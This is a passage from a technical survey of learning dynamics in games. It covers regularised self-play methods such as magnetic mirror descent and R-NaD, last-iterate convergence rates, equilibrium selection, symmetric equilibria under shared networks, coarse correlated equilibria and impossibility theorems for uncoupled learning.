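instead of r(a, b), and player 2 receives the negative, so the game is still zero-sum. A player who uses a move more often than the reference does pays for it, and the opponent collects the payment. Under the continuous learning rules that otherwise cycle, the distance to the equilibrium of the changed game now shrinks at a rate of at least α times the relative entropy between that equilibrium and current play. The paper also extends both the cycling result and the cure from single-move games to games with several moves and hidden information, such as poker.

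Magnetic mirror descent, from Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, builds the pull into the update itself. With g_t(a) for the current payoff of move a, each player sets

x_{t+1}(a) ∝ [x_t(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · e^(η g_t(a))]^(1/(1+αη))

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to sum to 1. With α = 0 this is multiplicative weights. For unconstrained numbers, such as x and y in the product game, the update takes a gradient step, adds αη times the reference, and divides everything by 1 + αη.

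In the xy game with η = 0.1, α = 0.1 and the reference at (0, 0), each gradient step multiplies the distance from the reference by √1.01, and the pull towards the reference then divides it by 1.01. After 100 steps the distance is about 0.61 of what it was. The theorem of Sokota and colleagues guarantees exactly this rate when the step size is at most α divided by the square of a constant, here 1, that measures how sharply payoffs respond to changes in strategy. If η stays at 0.1 but α is below about 0.05, the pull is too weak and the players spiral outwards.

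The theorem covers games with several decisions if the update works on complete plans, written as the probabilities of sequences of moves. Neural training instead adjusts the probabilities separately at each decision point. For that version, Sokota and colleagues show only that any strategy the update leaves unchanged is an equilibrium of the regularised game. Their evidence that play reaches such an equilibrium comes from experiments.

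### What a fixed reference leaves behind

A reference at the equilibrium does no harm, but nobody knows the equilibrium in advance. Suppose the reference in the xy game is (1, 0). Player 1 comes to rest where the pull towards 1 balances the incentive to move away, and player 2 where the pull towards 0 does the same:

y + α(x − 1) = 0
x − αy = 0

With α = 0.1 the solution is about (0.01, 0.10), not (0, 0). A weaker pull would reduce this error but require smaller steps and converge more slowly.

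The same thing happens in rock-paper-scissors. If both players are pulled with strength 0.1 towards the 50/25/25 mixture from the first section, they settle near 34 percent rock, 35 percent paper and 31 percent scissors. An opponent who always plays paper wins about 0.03 points a game against this strategy and 0.25 against the reference mixture, so learning removes most of the weakness. A reference of equal thirds would leave no error in this game, but a uniform reference also shifts the result in games whose equilibrium doesn't play all actions equally often.

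When the reference is uniform, the resting point of the changed game is called a quantal response equilibrium. Each player's probabilities are then proportional to e^(g(a)/α), so better moves get more weight but no move drops to zero. How exploitable the resting point is in the original game depends on that game, the reference and α.

Perolat and colleagues remove the error by moving the reference. Once play reaches the equilibrium of the changed game, they make that equilibrium the next reference, and learning starts again. Each new reference is closer to an equilibrium of the original game than the last, by at least the relative entropy between the two references. In the xy game, the first three references are at distances of 1, about 0.1 and about 0.01 from equilibrium. The method later became known as Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), and DeepMind used it to train the Stratego program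 DeepNash.

Play doesn't need to settle fully before each reset, but resetting too early removes the pull toward the reference, because that pull is zero when the reference equals the current strategy. In the xy game with η and α both 0.1, resetting the reference to the current position every 10 steps lets the distance from equilibrium grow by about 3 percent between resets. Resetting every 100 steps multiplies the distance by about 0.56 each time, which brings it to about 0.003 of its starting value after 1,000 steps. Waiting 1,000 steps before the first reset brings it only to about 0.1 of its starting value.

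A reference can also become stale. *GARIP* (2026), a preprint by the independent researcher Savcı, compares fixed references, periodic snapshots and a running average of past strategies. A snapshot replaced every K steps is K/2 steps old on average but K steps old just before replacement, while a running average with exponential weights has a constant age. In the preprint's neural-network tests, training collapsed when the oldest reference was too far behind. The running average also adds no fixed bias, because it exerts no pull when the current strategy matches the average. But on larger payoff tables, a strong pull towards the average made the two match too soon, and exploitability stayed at around 0.1. Savcı proves convergence only from starting points close to equilibrium.

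Another option is to keep the reference fixed and reduce α. If the designer knows the number of rounds T in advance and sets α accordingly, the final strategy has a gap of about (log T)/T. Cai and colleagues object that a guarantee for one preset round is easy to obtain, because any no-regret learner could run for T − 1 rounds and then switch to its average. Reducing α gradually gives a guarantee that holds at every round, but the known rate is only about T^(−1/4).

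### Playing the average as the current strategy

The same trick can work at every round. In a 2025 paper, Cai and colleagues have each player run a learning rule privately and play the average of the strategies the rule has produced so far. The last iterate of play is then the average iterate of the private rule, so the proofs about averages apply to it directly.

The private rule needs payoffs against the opponent's latest private strategy, but each player faces only the average of the opponent's private strategies. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, each player can calculate the missing payoffs without knowing the opponent's rule. For example, if paper earns 0.20 on average against the opponent's first nine private strategies and 0.19 on average against the first ten, it earned 10 × 0.19 − 9 × 0.20 = 0.10 against the tenth.

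With optimistic multiplicative weights as the private rule, the last iterate has a duality gap of order (log d)/T, where d is the larger of the two players' move counts. Earlier methods with a 1/T rate had bounds that grew as a power of d. This also avoids the weakness of optimistic multiplicative weights described above, because the average of that rule's iterates converges quickly in every game.

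The reconstruction magnifies errors. By round 1,000, an error of 0.001 in each of the two averages can become an error of about 2 in the reconstructed payoff, as large as the whole range of payoffs in rock-paper-scissors. A second obstacle for neural networks is that each player's strategy is an average of many earlier strategies, which a network would have to represent. Training methods for the last iterate try to avoid this problem.

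### When players see only their own payoffs

All the rates so far assume that players know what every move would have earned. A player who sees only the payoff of the move it chose has to try moves to learn about them, and the guarantees are much weaker. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) traces progress on the case where the opponent's move is also hidden. The best known last-iterate rate was about t^(−1/8) in 2023, and Cai and colleagues improved it to t^(−1/5) in 2025. A 2026 result reached t^(−1/4), but by Zhang's reading of its proof, the bound grows as the square of the number of moves.

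Seeing the opponent's move helps a great deal. Zhang's algorithm then has a gap of about √(d/t) at every round t with high probability, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithmic factors. This setting suits self-play because the training program can record both players' moves.

| What each player sees after a round | Best last-iterate rate, ignoring logarithms | Rounds needed to halve the gap |
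|---|---|---|
| What every move would have earned | 1/t | 2 times as many |
| Its own payoff and the opponent's move | 1/√t | 4 times as many |
| Only its own payoff | t^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |

These rates describe how the gap scales, but the constants can be very large. With three moves per player and an allowed failure probability of 10 percent, the first phase of Zhang's algorithm lasts at least 7 million rounds under its published settings and guarantees only that the duality gap falls from 2 to 1. The proof covers only payoff tables, not neural networks.

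### Which equilibrium a method finds

When a zero-sum game has several equilibria, the one a method reaches can depend on the method and its settings. For example, if rock-paper-scissors has an extra move, stone, that behaves exactly like rock, then in equilibrium rock and stone together are played a third of the time, split in any way. Fictitious play that breaks ties in favour of rock never plays stone. Magnetic mirror descent with equal starting weights and a uniform reference plays rock and stone a sixth of the time each, because the two moves always earn the same payoff. If the reference instead favours rock over stone by three to one, it settles on playing rock a quarter of the time and stone a twelfth.

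*Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) cites an argument that zero-sum games with more than one equilibrium have measure zero, which means that randomly drawn payoffs almost never produce one. Games that people design are less random, and Kuhn poker, a two-player game with a three-card deck, has a range of equilibria that differ in how often the first player bluffs. *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* (2024) finds large classes of zero-sum games with more than two players, built from two-player contests between them, that lack a unique equilibrium.

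Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, tested which equilibrium each method selects in six small games whose equilibria are all known. All the methods computed payoffs exactly, with no sampling or neural networks. In the three games with symmetric sets of equilibria, every method that converged, except fictitious play, found the same equilibrium. In the other three, R-NaD with a uniform starting reference found or came very close to the equilibrium with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread probabilities. CFR+, a faster version of counterfactual regret minimisation, selected a less evenly spread one. In Kuhn poker, the bluffing frequency is 0.201 at the highest-entropy equilibrium, compared with 0.180 for R-NaD and 0.068 for CFR+.

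Leal then generated 180 random games, each with one or more extra moves that always earn exactly the value of the game. R-NaD and CFR+ both converged in 162 of them. R-NaD reached the highest-entropy equilibrium in all 162, and CFR+ reached one with lower entropy in 94 percent. Changing R-NaD's initial reference changed the equilibrium it found, so its preference for high entropy comes from the uniform reference. Magnetic mirror descent with a weak fixed reference failed to converge in several of the original games, which fits the xy example, where a weak pull can't stop the spiral.

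All these equilibria guarantee the same minimum payoff, so the choice among them matters only against opponents who make mistakes. In Kuhn poker the highest-entropy equilibrium did better against flawed opponents, but in the games without hidden information no equilibrium was best overall, and the differences were below 0.02 points in every case. The study is a preprint by a single author and covers only very small games. Leal presents the link between regularisation and entropy as a conjecture, and nobody has tested whether it holds for a network trained on a game the size of Stratego.

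## Symmetric equilibria and what one shared network can represent

When one network plays every seat, it gives the same action probabilities to any two seats that receive the same input. So if the inputs don't differ between seats, shared-parameter self-play can only find equilibria in which every seat uses the same strategy. Such an equilibrium always exists when the seats are interchangeable, but it may be much worse for the players than an equilibrium in which they take different roles.

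### Nash's theorem

A symmetry of a game is a relabelling of the players and their pure strategies that leaves the payoffs unchanged. In rock-paper-scissors, the players can swap seats, or both can rename rock as paper, paper as scissors and scissors as rock. In matching pennies, one player wants the coins to match and the other doesn't, so swapping seats is a symmetry only if one player's coin is also turned over. Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium that all its symmetries leave unchanged.

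The proof uses a rule for adjusting strategies. Each player adds weight to every pure strategy that would earn more than their current mixture, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The rule leaves a set of strategies, one per player, unchanged exactly when that set is an equilibrium. Since the rule depends only on payoffs, it turns a symmetric set into another symmetric set. At least one symmetric set exists, because everybody can play all moves equally often, and averaging any two symmetric sets gives another. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rule that maps such a collection into itself must leave at least one member unchanged, and that member is a symmetric equilibrium.

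In rock-paper-scissors the theorem gives the equilibrium without any calculation, because equal thirds is the only mixture that stays the same when the moves are renamed. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them*, point out that the same is true of the five-move version with lizard and Spock.

The theorem only proves that a symmetric equilibrium exists. In Nash's matching game from the first section (1 each for matching, -10 each otherwise), swapping the names of the two actions is a symmetry, so the only equilibrium that respects every symmetry is for both players to toss a coin. This equilibrium is mixed, and each player gets -4.5 on average, compared with 1 for matching. It is also unstable, because if one player plays one action slightly more often, the other's best response is to play that action all the time. If the players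 only have to use the same strategy, as with a shared network, there are three symmetric equilibria: both always choose the first action, both always choose the second, or both toss a coin.

### Why sharing costs nothing in a symmetric zero-sum game

If a two-player zero-sum game with interchangeable seats has an equilibrium, it also has one in which both players use the same strategy, so sharing one network between the seats doesn't rule out equilibrium play. *Nash equilibria of symmetric zero sum games*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a short proof. Suppose (a, b) is an equilibrium. Both players must earn 0, because a player who earned less could copy the opponent's strategy, and two identical strategies break even on average. If both players use b, they also earn 0. If some strategy c earned more than 0 against b, player 1 could have gained in the original equilibrium by switching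 from a to c. No such c exists, so (b, b) is also an equilibrium.

Both seats can therefore use one strategy and keep the full minimax guarantee. Sharing also simplifies exploitability to the amount a best response wins against the shared strategy. This result concerns only what a network can represent, but the cycling described in the previous section can still prevent training from finding the equilibrium.

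Chess isn't symmetric, because White moves first. The LessWrong post explains that it becomes symmetric if a coin toss decides who plays White. A strategy for this larger game is a plan for each colour, and one network can represent both plans if its input includes the colour it is playing.

### When the players need different actions

Suppose two players each earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. If player 1 chooses the first action with probability p and player 2 with probability q, each earns

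p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

A shared network that has no information about its seat must take the first action with the same probability in both seats, so p = q. Each player's expected payoff is then 2p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.5. This is an equilibrium, since either action earns 0.5 against an opponent who chooses each action with probability 0.5. But if one player always takes the first action and the other always takes the second, both earn 1, and that is an equilibrium too.

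If p = 0.5 + a and q = 0.5 + b, the payoff is 0.5 − 2ab. If only one player moves away from 0.5, the payoff stays at 0.5. If both move by 0.1 in the same direction, it falls to 0.48, and if they move by 0.1 in opposite directions, it rises to 0.52. A shared network can't move its two copies in opposite directions. When the copies choose different actions and win, the reward strengthens both actions equally, so the two updates cancel. A later section discusses this effect in language models.

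The loss from sharing one strategy can grow quickly with the number of players. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, consider a team with an even number n of players. The team earns 1 only if the first half all choose one action and the second half all choose the other. Only two of the 2^n combinations of actions succeed, so the best shared strategy earns 2/2^n on average. That is 0.5 for two players, 0.125 for four and about 0.002 for ten, while a team with fixed roles always earns 1.

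### Local optima in symmetric teams

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) studies games in which all players receive the same payoff. One example is the different-actions game with 1 added to every payoff, told as a story about two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers. The paper's first theorem shows that if interchangeable players share a strategy that no small shared change would improve, that strategy is a Nash equilibrium, so no player can gain by changing alone, however large the change.

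To see why, suppose that one player on a team of ten could raise the team's payoff by switching to some action. If all ten members shift 0.1 percent of their probability to that action, the chance that exactly one of them switches is about 1 percent, and the chance that two or more do is about 0.0045 percent. The smaller the shift, the larger the first chance is relative to the second. A small enough shared shift therefore raises the team's average payoff, however much several switches at once would lower it, so the original strategy was not a local optimum.

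If shared training reaches such an optimum, the team can improve only if at least two copies change. The converse of the theorem is false. For example, if the players earn 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, tossing a coin is an equilibrium, but it is the worst shared strategy.

Emmons and colleagues extend the theorem to several competing teams. Suppose two teams of two play the different-actions game separately, and each team's score is its own result minus the other's. If all four players toss coins, they are in equilibrium, because no individual can gain by changing strategy alone. But either team is exploitable, because an opposing team with assigned roles would beat it by 0.5 points a game on average.

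The theorem is about local optima in strategies, but training adjusts a network's weights, and the network may be unable to make the small strategy change that the proof requires. The proof also doesn't cover agents that draw continuous actions from a bell-shaped distribution, because they can't add probability to a single action. If training stops slightly short of the optimum, so that the team's joint strategy is within 0.01 of it in total variation distance, and payoffs lie between -1 and 1, no player can gain more than 0.04 by changing strategy alone.

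### How often the shared optimum is unstable

Emmons and colleagues' second theorem states that when players no longer have to match, a shared local optimum remains a local optimum only if it is deterministic. The theorem excludes special cases in which mixing makes no difference or several players are indifferent between actions. In a mixed equilibrium, no player's change affects the payoff on its own, but some combination of changes must. Some of these combinations do better than average, so a small joint move towards one of them, such as the shift from 0.5 to 0.52, raises the payoff.

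A deterministic shared strategy can be stable even if it isn't the best possible. In another of their examples, ten robots earn 1 if all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose a different action, c. When all ten use the same strategy, exactly one chooses b at most 39 percent of the time, so choosing a is the best shared strategy, and no small joint change improves on it.

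To find out how common instability is, they generated 100 team games for each combination of two to five players and two to five actions. They searched each game for the best shared strategy 20 times, 10 with a standard optimiser and 10 with replicator dynamics, in which an action's share grows when it earns more than the average. When payoffs were random, the best strategy they found was mixed, and so unstable, in 36 to 60 percent of games, depending on the game's size. In games where the highest payoffs always came from everybody choosing the same action, the best strategy they found was never mixed.

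They also measured how much payoff a team can lose through instability. In the unstable games, they changed the players' payoffs by a vanishingly small amount, chosen to do the most harm, and then let every player switch to a best response at once. The team's average payoff fell by 56 to 90 percent, depending on the game's size. In the different-actions game, for example, if both coin-tossing players acquire a tiny preference for the first action, both switch to it and earn nothing. This is a severe test, since real learners usually change more gradually and the games people design don't typically have random payoffs. But it shows that an equilibrium can be safe against any single player's change and still fail when several players change together.

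### Ways to break the symmetry

Two separate networks trained on the different-actions game usually end up in different roles and earn 1 each. Each player's gradient is −2 times the amount by which the other's probability of choosing the first action exceeds 0.5. If player 1 slightly favours the first action, player 2 moves towards the second, which pushes player 1 further towards the first. Small random differences between the networks at the start therefore tend to grow. Which network takes which role is random, and this matters when agents from separate runs meet, as a later section discusses.

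Separate networks still make identical updates if they start from the same strategy and learn from exact payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues note that some forms of self-play, such as regret learning with full feedback, implicitly respect symmetries in this way. Large simultaneous updates can also fail. In a game that rewards choosing different actions, if both players choose the first action and then both switch to a best response, they both choose the second. Kuba and colleagues instead update the players one after another, each responding to the changes already made, and prove that an idealised version of this method never lowers the team's payoff.

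Breaking symmetry can leave players worse off. In a version of the game of chicken described by Tewolde and colleagues, both players get 0 if both give way and -10 if neither does. If only one gives way, that player gets -1 and the other gets 1. In the symmetric equilibrium, each gives way 90 percent of the time and loses 0.1 on average (the paper omits the minus sign). Each player prefers the equilibrium in which only the other gives way, but if both act on that preference, neither gives way and both lose 10.

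*Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Terry, Grammel and colleagues, 2020) shows that one policy can reproduce any set of separate policies if each player's input includes a label for its seat or identity. The policy looks up which player it is and acts accordingly, so it can represent every equilibrium of the game, including those in which players take different roles. The argument proves only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it, although the paper describes it as a proof of convergence to optimal policies.

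Training can fail to find a policy that a shared network can represent. *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing* (2021) reports a task in which each agent only had to learn to move towards its own colour. Separate networks learned this easily, but a shared network with an identity input had trouble. In other tasks with rare rewards, a shared network did better than separate ones, apparently because it pooled the agents' rewards into a more useful learning signal.

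Some methods share only part of the policy. *Events as Triggers for Behavioral Diversity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Diversity Control, a 2024 method that gives every agent a common policy plus its own deviation and scales the deviations until the agents differ by a chosen amount. This suits the different-actions game, but in a matching game the same required difference would force the players away from their best equilibria. With language models, a prompt can give each agent its identity. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) found that agents given personas and told to reason about one another developed distinct and stable identities.

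An observation that always reveals a player's seat works like an identity label. Private information that varies from game to game breaks the symmetry only partly. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, two robots on a team reach a resource that only one can use. It is worth 6 to a robot with high need and 4 to one with low need. Each level of need is equally likely, and each robot knows only its own. If both robots are cautious, one gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, it takes the resource. If both are aggressive, they destroy it.

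The best shared plan is for each robot to be cautious when its need is low and aggressive one time in six when its need is high. This plan is an equilibrium and earns the team about 5.04 on average. The paper gives 4.28 because it counts the resource as worth 4 whenever both robots are cautious and at least one has high need. The team earns 5.25 on average if only robot 1 is ever aggressive, and only when its need is high.

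A coin toss that both players see solves Nash's matching game. Both choose the first action on heads and the second on tails, and they earn 1 instead of -4.5. The coin toss doesn't help a shared network in the different-actions game, because both copies still receive the same input. There the signal has to assign the first action to one player and the second to the other. Neither player gains by departing from its assigned action, which makes the arrangement a correlated equilibrium. It isn't a Nash equilibrium of the original game, because the players' choices are no longer independent.

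**History in repeated play.** If the players meet repeatedly and remember earlier rounds, they can use random choices to settle who takes which role. Tewolde and colleagues give a rule of this kind for a matching game. In the different-actions game, both players can toss a coin each round until their actions differ, then keep those actions. On average they match once before differing, so each earns about 99 over 100 rounds. One network can play both seats, and the rule is an equilibrium of the repeated game, because while the other player is still tossing a coin, no action has more than a 50 percent chance of differing from theirs.

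### How hard symmetric equilibria are to compute

Tewolde and colleagues show how to find, in polynomial time, an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game that respects every symmetry of the game, without computing the symmetries first. They choose the equilibrium with the smallest sum of squared probabilities. Applying a symmetry to it gives an equilibrium with the same sum. If the two were different, their midpoint would be an equilibrium with a smaller sum, which is impossible, so the symmetry must leave the chosen equilibrium unchanged. The same argument works for entropy, so the highest-entropy equilibrium from the previous section also respects every symmetry.

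In general games, finding a symmetric equilibrium is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a fixed-point argument guarantees a solution, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for its hardest members. Finding any equilibrium of a general game is equally hard, so requiring symmetry doesn't make the problem harder in the worst case.

In team games with a common payoff, requiring a symmetric equilibrium makes the problem harder. If the players may take different roles, the largest entry in the payoff table gives an equilibrium. Finding a symmetric equilibrium is CLS-complete, which makes it as hard as the general problem of following a gradient to a point where it vanishes. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that gradient descent is essentially the best general method available, barring a breakthrough in complexity theory. The problem becomes easy again if the symmetries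 leave only a few distinct actions.

Finding a symmetric equilibrium can be hard even in zero-sum games when the two sides are teams. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete in symmetric zero-sum games between two teams of three.

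## What learning guarantees outside two-player zero-sum games

The proof that average play approaches a Nash equilibrium relies on one player's winnings cancelling the other's losses. Without this cancellation, low regret still limits how often each combination of moves can occur, but we may learn little from this about any one player's strategy.

### Coarse correlated equilibrium

Two friends each choose between a café and a park. Each gets nothing if they choose different places. Player 1, who chooses the row, prefers to meet at the park, and player 2 prefers the café. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first.

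| | Café | Park |
|---|---|---|
| Café | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Park | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

MacQueen (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play via Polymatrix Decomposability*, analyses this game, known as the battle of the sexes. Suppose both friends see the same coin toss and go to the café on heads and the park on tails. Each earns 1.5 on average. If only player 2 followed the coin, player 1 would average 1 by always going to the park and 0.5 by always going to the café. The same holds for player 2 with the places reversed, so neither gains by committing to one place in advance. A probability distribution over combinations of moves with this property is a coarse correlated equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' choices are independent.

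In a coarse correlated equilibrium, no player has positive regret. So if every player is a no-regret learner, the distribution of joint play (the share of rounds in which each combination of moves occurred) approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, however many players there are. The learners don't need a shared coin to correlate their moves, because responding to the same history can do so.

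The set of coarse correlated equilibria can be large. According to *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), no-regret play can produce every coarse correlated equilibrium of a game. The record of play can also approach the set without settling on any member of it. An agent that leaves training also loses the correlation between its choices and those of its training partners. In the example of the two friends, each friend's average strategy is to choose each place half the time. If they choose independently, they meet half the time and earn 0.75 each, but player 1 would earn 1 by always going to the park. The two average strategies are therefore not a Nash equilibrium, although they would be in a two-player zero-sum game.

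The guarantees for two-player zero-sum games don't extend to zero-sum games with more players. MacQueen repeats a standard argument for this. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who has no choices and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total, but the original players still face the same problem.

### Low regret can allow dominated strategies

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more whatever the opponents do. No Nash equilibrium uses such a strategy, but Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012) show in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play* that a coarse correlated equilibrium can put all its weight on strictly dominated strategies.

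In a version of their example, two players earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Each action also has a copy, which matches the same actions but earns its user 0.4 less. Suppose both players use the copy of the first action in half the rounds and the copy of the second in the other half. They always match, so each earns 0.6. A player who always chose one of the original actions would match only half the time and earn 0.5, so neither player has any regret, even though every move they make is strictly dominated. The example works for any penalty up to 0.5.

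Many common learning rules avoid this outcome. A copy's regret is always 0.4 lower than the original's, so once all regrets are close to zero or below, the copy's regret is negative. Regret matching gives moves with negative regret zero probability as long as some other move has positive regret.

### Shapley's game

In 1964 Lloyd Shapley published a three-by-three game in which fictitious play never converges. It is equivalent to rock-paper-scissors except that the loser gets 0 instead of -1, so losing is no worse than a tie. The only equilibrium is still for both players to choose each move with equal probability, and each then earns 1/3 on average.

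In this game, fictitious play means choosing the move that beats the opponent's most frequent move so far. Suppose player 1 opens with rock and player 2 with paper, and both break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. After a few rounds, play looks like this:

| Rounds | Player 1 | Player 2 | Winner | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24–37 | Rock | Paper | Player 2 | 14 |
| 38–58 | Scissors | Paper | Player 1 | 21 |
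| 59–89 | Scissors | Rock | Player 2 | 31 |
| 90–135 | Paper | Rock | Player 1 | 46 |

The loser keeps losing until the winner's current move becomes the winner's most frequent one, and then switches to the move that beats it. Each losing streak is about 1.47 times as long as the last. Because the streaks grow in proportion to the rounds already played, each move's share of a player's past choices keeps swinging between about 13 and 59 percent instead of settling.

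After 135 rounds, player 1 has won 81 times and player 2 has won 54 times. The best fixed move would have won 83 times for player 1 and 56 times for player 2. Each player therefore has an average regret of about 0.015, and their joint play is close to a coarse correlated equilibrium. Their average strategies are not close to a Nash equilibrium. Player 2 has played rock in 61 percent of rounds, and if both players drew their moves independently from their averages, player 1 could gain about 0.23 a round by always playing paper.

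Every round has a winner, so together the players earn 1 point a round, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium. If they instead open with the same move and break ties the same way, they tie every round and earn nothing, even though each player's average play approaches one third on each move.

*Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) proves that fictitious play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria when the players adjust continuously. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that, in Shapley's game, regret matching and similar rules end up at the game's equilibrium or on its cycle. When MacQueen ran regret matching on a slightly modified version of the game, the joint record of play kept cycling with ever longer periods, even as the players' regret fell.

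### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Shapley's example shows that particular learning rules can fail to converge to Nash equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2003) extends this negative result to a much larger class, uncoupled learning rules. Under an uncoupled rule, each player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and on that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Fictitious play and replicator dynamics are both uncoupled.

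The proof uses a game in which three players each choose between two options. Player 1 earns 1 for choosing differently from player 2, player 2 for choosing differently from player 3, and player 3 for choosing differently from player 1. The only equilibrium is for every player to pick each option with equal probability.

- Change player 3's payoffs slightly, so that one way of differing from player 1 is worth more than the other. In the new equilibrium players 2 and 3 still toss coins, but player 1 shifts to, say, 51 percent, because this keeps player 3 indifferent.
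- A rule that converges to the new equilibrium must leave player 1 at rest there.
- Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave player 1 at rest at 51 percent in the original game, when the others are at 50.
- The same is true of every nearby probability and of each player, so no player's own displacement pulls that player back towards 50 percent.

An equilibrium is stable only if small displacements shrink in every direction. The growth rates in all directions add up to the sum of the players' self-corrections, which is zero here, so if displacements shrink in one direction, they must grow in another.

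The theorem covers uncoupled learning rules that are smooth and deterministic, run in continuous time, and use only the current strategies. No such rule converges stably to equilibrium in every game close to this one, even though each of these games has a single equilibrium. The theorem does not apply to two-player zero-sum games because each player can infer the opponent's payoffs from their own.

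Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2006), show that uncoupled players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium whenever one exists. Such methods are essentially searches and can take very long. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that with n players and two actions each, any uncoupled method needs a number of rounds exponential in n to reach even an approximate equilibrium in the worst case. Anticipating the other players helps only in some games. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes an anticipatory version of replicator dynamics that can reach the mixed equilibrium of one four-player game but not the identical equilibrium of another.

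*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) drops the condition that players ignore each other's payoffs. It considers every continuous, deterministic rule without memory, whatever information about the game it uses. Its example is a three-by-three game whose equilibria form a closed loop in the four-dimensional space of strategies. No such rule can make all play flow steadily onto the loop, because the whole space would then have to share the loop's basic shape, and only the loop has a hole. The argument also works for approximate equilibria, in which players may gain up to about 0.09 by switching strategies when payoffs range from 0 to 1. This version covers a set of games with positive measure, so it doesn't depend on an exact coincidence in the payoffs.

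The theorem of Milionis and colleagues assumes a measure of progress that falls whenever play is away from equilibrium and is equal at all connected equilibria. Their summary, that some starting points never lead to an equilibrium, is therefore too strong, as *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) explains. Without the second requirement, a trivial rule that picks one equilibrium and moves straight towards it works in every game, including the loop game. However, play that begins beside a different point on the loop moves away from that point.

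The trivial rule, which steps straight toward an equilibrium, requires knowing that equilibrium in advance, so it isn't really learning. Biggar and colleagues prove that computing even one of its steps in polynomial time for all games would imply P = PPAD, because the step gives a line through the equilibrium and finding an equilibrium on a given line is easy. They also show that an efficient rule that converges in every game, with an efficiently computable measure of its progress, would imply PPAD = CLS, which few complexity theorists believe. They conjecture but have not proved that an efficient rule without such a measure would imply P = PPAD. So an efficient rule that converges in every game remains possible, though nobody has found one in more than seventy years.

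Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game directly is also PPAD-complete, even with only two players or when a sufficiently close approximation is enough. Deciding whether a game has more than one Nash equilibrium is NP-hard. Coarse correlated equilibria can be computed efficiently, which is consistent with simple learners reaching them. These hardness results describe the worst case, and many games are much easier.

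### Where common learners settle

An equilibrium is strict if each player's strategy is the only best response to the others', so all the strategies are pure. Meeting at the café and meeting at the park are both strict equilibria. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that regret matching and similar rules are very likely to stay at a strict equilibrium once the record of play is close enough to it, because every other move then has negative regret.

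The friends' third equilibrium is mixed. Player 1 goes to the café a third of the time, player 2 goes two thirds of the time, and each earns 2/3. This equilibrium is unstable, like the coin toss in Nash's matching game. Milionis and colleagues cite proofs that, in almost all games, every equilibrium in which some player randomises is unstable under the follow-the-regularised-leader family of learning rules.

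Pure equilibria are often easy to reach when they exist. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule in which each player switches to a best response with a fixed probability each round and otherwise repeats their last move. Among games without ties that have a pure equilibrium, the share in which this rule can fail to reach one shrinks exponentially with the number of players, provided each player has few enough actions. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, which require failure in only one game. However, the result weights all possible rankings of outcomes equally, and games that people design are not typical of that collection. It also gives no bound on how long the rule takes.

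Learning has a stronger guarantee in potential games, where a single function, the potential, rises whenever any player improves their own payoff by changing strategy alone. Players who improve one at a time therefore never return to an earlier combination of strategies. The simplest case is a game in which everyone receives the same payoff. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk show that in two-player potential games, regret matching and similar rules approach connected sets of Nash equilibria with constant payoffs, though these equilibria may still be poor for the players.

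### Equilibrium strategies that don't combine

Suppose one training run of the café game settles on the café and another on the park. If player 1 comes from the first run and player 2 from the second, each plays a strategy from a strict equilibrium, but both earn 0. A later section covers measured failures of this kind.

None of player 1's equilibrium strategies protects against such a mismatch:

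| Player 1's strategy | Payoff if player 2 picks the café | Payoff if player 2 picks the park | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always café | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always park | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Café 1/3 of the time (mixed equilibrium) | 1/3 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Café 2/3 of the time (no equilibrium) | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The safest strategy isn't part of any equilibrium, as it always would be in a two-player zero-sum game.

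### Many-player games built from two-player contests

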